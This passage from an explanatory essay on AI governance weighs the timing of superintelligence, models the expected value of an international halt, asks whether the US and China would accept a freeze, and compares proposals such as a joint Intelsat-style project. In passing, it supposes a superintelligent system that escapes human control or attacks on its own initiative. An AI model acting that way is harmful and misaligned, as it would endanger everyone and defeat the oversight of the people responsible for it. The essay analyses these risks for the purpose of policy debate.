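where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A third option is to build it later, which is better if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first figure in each cell is calculated with all years of life valued equally, and the second with each year valued 3% less than the one before.

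| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait / no wait | No wait / never build | No wait / never build |
| 1% | No wait / no wait | No wait / 29 years | 14 years / 93 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9 years / 11 years | 16 years / 17 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.8 years / 4.9 years |

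The falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18% after a year. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore sometimes accept a wait of ten years or more. The wait worth accepting is short when the risk starts low or safety research moves fast. It can also be short when research is very slow, because waiting then achieves little.

When Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up after general intelligence arrives, he often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Where tests can reveal danger, he would base the length of the pause on the results. But the pause would come just when a government had the most to gain by continuing and the most to fear from a rival. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody controls the timing as his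 models assume, and says the models alone don't justify any policy.

The focus on people alive today matters even more. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that this focus is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, so people who care about them should accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk. They would still have a reason not to wait forever, because another disaster might strike first. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which waiting another year is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe outcome exceeds the chance of another disaster that year. For example, raising the chance of safety from 80% to 81% is a proportional gain of 1.25%, which justifies a year's wait if the chance of another disaster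 that year is below 1.25%.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish people who want to survive would have reason to accept even more risk. An ageing president or chief executive may therefore want to move faster than is good for everyone else.

### An expected-value example

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, but his waiting times don't account for a halt that breaks down. This example does, using invented numbers. A good future with superintelligence scores 100, and a catastrophe scores 0, whether it comes from loss of control, war or permanent dictatorship. Governments plan a ten-year halt. If it holds, it cuts the risk of catastrophe in half. If it fails, it fails after five years and raises the risk by half compared with no halt, because chips have piled up and governments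 no longer trust each other.

Let p be the risk without a halt, f the chance that the halt fails, and c the points lost for each year of delay. The expected score with a halt is

100 × [1 − p(0.5 + f)] − c(10 − 5f).

Someone who counts only people alive today might set c at 0.75, because about 0.75% of them die each year. Someone who gives equal weight to a very long future might set it at 0.01.

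| Whose lives count | Risk without a halt | Chance the halt fails | Score without a halt | Score with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations too | 20% | 30% | 80 | 83.9 |
| Only people alive today | 20% | 30% | 80 | 77.6 |
| Only people alive today | 50% | 30% | 50 | 53.6 |
| Future generations too | 20% | 60% | 80 | 77.9 |
| Future generations too | 50% | 60% | 50 | 44.9 |

The top two rows differ only in whose lives are counted, but they lead to opposite conclusions. When the risk is 20% and the halt has a 30% chance of failing, the halt is worthwhile only if the harm from a year's delay is less than about 0.47 points. At a risk of 50%, that limit rises to about 1.2 points, so even someone who counts only people alive today should support the halt.

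For people who give weight to future generations, delay does almost no harm, so whether a halt is worth having depends on how likely it is to fail. A halt with a 60% chance of failing makes things worse, and the more dangerous AI is, the more harm such a halt does. Believing that AI is very dangerous is therefore not enough to justify a halt that will probably fail.

That result depends on how much harm a failed halt does. If h is the risk after a halt that holds and b the risk after one that breaks down, a halt lowers the overall risk when

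f < (p − h)/(b − h).

If the risk is 20% without a halt, 10% after a successful one and 30% after a failed one, a halt is worth trying only if its chance of failure is below 50%. If a failed halt raised the risk only to 22%, that threshold would rise to 83%. If a failed halt left the risk at 20%, even a small chance of success would justify trying, provided delay had few downsides. Freezing chip production can therefore make a halt more desirable even if it doesn't make the halt more likely to last, because national projects would have fewer chips to race with if it failed.

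### How the starting point changes the balance

A halt that starts from light-touch development has the best chance of being fair. No country is about to win the race, so there is less reason to attack, and many governments can help design the enforcement. But people can easily see the benefits they give up, while the danger is still in dispute. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. That objection was stronger in 2023 than in late 2026, when AI was already speeding up the work of AI researchers.

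Halting when one side is about to win the race could prevent more harm. Suppose the risk is 40% if the race continues, 10% if a halt holds and 50% if it fails. The halt would then be worth trying if its chance of failing was below 75%. But the leader might keep its best system and enforce the halt alone, so that even a successful halt carried a 30% risk, mostly from lock-in. The halt would then be worth trying only if its chance of failing was below 50%. Much of the value of a late halt therefore depends on whether the leader shares control of it.

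Under sabotage deterrence, threats already restrain AI development, so a halt adds less. If the risk without a halt is only 15%, and the risks after a successful or failed halt are again 10% and 30%, a halt reduces risk only if its chance of failing is below 25%. If the threats are likely to cause a war, the risk without a halt might be 25%, and the limit rises to 75%. Someone who thinks deterrence is stable therefore has little reason to replace it, but someone who expects it to end in war should want inspections and agreed limits soon.

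### Would each state accept a freeze?

A strict freeze would leave every country where it is. The United States would keep its lead over China, with slightly better models and about seven times as many AI chips. Trump says he wants to stay ahead and argues that slowing down would let China catch up quickly, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. His argument is a good objection to America pausing alone. But a verified joint freeze would in principle keep the United States ahead, unless China cheats or keeps improving in areas the agreement doesn't cover.

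China would have more to complain about. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* quotes CNN journalist John Liu, who saw no indication that China would match an American slowdown. But Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls, so these reactions don't show how Beijing would respond to a more equal offer.

China might prefer a common ceiling on AI capability that both countries could reach but not pass. Its models are only months behind America's, so it would soon catch up, while a freeze on chips would leave it with far less computing power for years. Washington would probably prefer the chip freeze for the same reason. A deal could set a common ceiling and gradually narrow the gap in chips, if American leaders were willing to give up some of their advantage.

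Countries that are behind in AI would not want to stay behind forever. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, five states may keep their weapons and the rest promise not to build any, and many governments resent this. Countries behind in AI would have more reason to accept a halt if it gave them access to existing models and a say in when it ended.

A government's willingness to accept a freeze also depends on the starting point. A government that expects to win within weeks has the least reason to accept one, while its rival has the most. Under sabotage deterrence, both governments already stay below a limit, so they would give up less by accepting a freeze.

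### What each side gets right

MIRI's best argument is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. If superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone, even a halt with serious drawbacks is better, and governments can relax it once they know more. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, adds in Persuasion that governments must act before better chips and algorithms make monitoring impossible. The argument is weakest for a halt lasting several decades, because those same improvements would make it harder to maintain.

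Aschenbrenner's case for winning first is strongest if alignment needs only months of work and the American lead is long. The United States could then stop to check its systems without trusting China to keep a treaty. But the lead is probably too short for that, and the plan requires a leader who would stop.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and co-authors, proposes that states deter their rivals from dangerous AI projects while continuing to compete. States would also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and build up domestic industries such as chips and drones. This policy needs no world authority, so it carries less risk of lock-in than a halt, and people could go on benefiting from ordinary AI. If states can detect and stop a dangerous project in time, they get much of a halt's protection without having to agree on one. If automated research makes it impossible to stop projects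 in time, states have neither that protection nor an agreement to halt.

Kapoor and colleagues look for safety outside the AI companies. They expect capabilities to improve quickly, people and organisations to change more slowly, and powerful models to remain widely available. They therefore want governments to reform their institutions and make society more resilient, with alignment as one defence among many. They criticise those who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate its own research, but in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by AI agents.

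Resilience is useful on every pathway, and better defences against cyberattacks or epidemics would also reduce the harm if a halt failed. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. It argues that governments should invest heavily in resilience now, because otherwise they may have to fall back on tighter controls that are more burdensome and less effective. That is a good reason to start with resilience, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligent system that attacks on its own initiative, since such a system could look for whatever weaknesses remained.

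According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute warns that a moratorium by one country would help China, and cites Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. A stronger version of the argument holds that even a joint agreement would favor China, because American companies face journalists, courts and whistleblowers, which would make it harder for the United States to cheat. This is a serious reason to insist on inspections, but a weaker reason to keep racing if the winner would probably lose control of its AI.

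Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He and MIRI therefore disagree partly about whether companies can build it safely, and further research could provide evidence on that.

### Between racing and halting

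Some proposals would let AI advance under international supervision. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and prevent other states from building dangerous systems. This would delay fewer benefits than a halt and give countries more reason to stay in the agreement. But it works only if regulators can tell which systems are safe, and approving a dangerous model by mistake could be fatal.

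According to Axios, *AI 2040*'s Plan A also allows monitored progress, with several companies in different countries moving slowly towards superintelligence. Economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People would therefore lose much less to delay than under a full halt, though they would have less time to adapt. Because the companies would stay close together, one would be less likely to become dominant if the plan broke down, but several would be much nearer to superintelligence than they would be after a halt.

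A joint international project would replace the competing developers, so its members could slow down without fear of being overtaken. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought propose following the example of Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The United States held about 61% of the votes at first, and the members started under temporary rules that they renegotiated a few years later. A similar AI project might suit the United States because the country would begin with most of the control, while its partners would get a share of something they could not build alone. Temporary rules would let the members start before they had settled every dispute.

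The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Rival satellite networks did little harm, but a Chinese competitor to an American-led AI project would bring back the race. If China joined, the project would have to share methods with a country whose spies Washington is trying to keep out. The project would also concentrate a great deal of power in one place, which made Hadshar and Tom Davidson sceptical of a single Western project. Foreign partners with real votes and access to the systems could make a takeover harder, though they would have little protection if the United States held a majority of the votes, as it did in Intelsat's early years.
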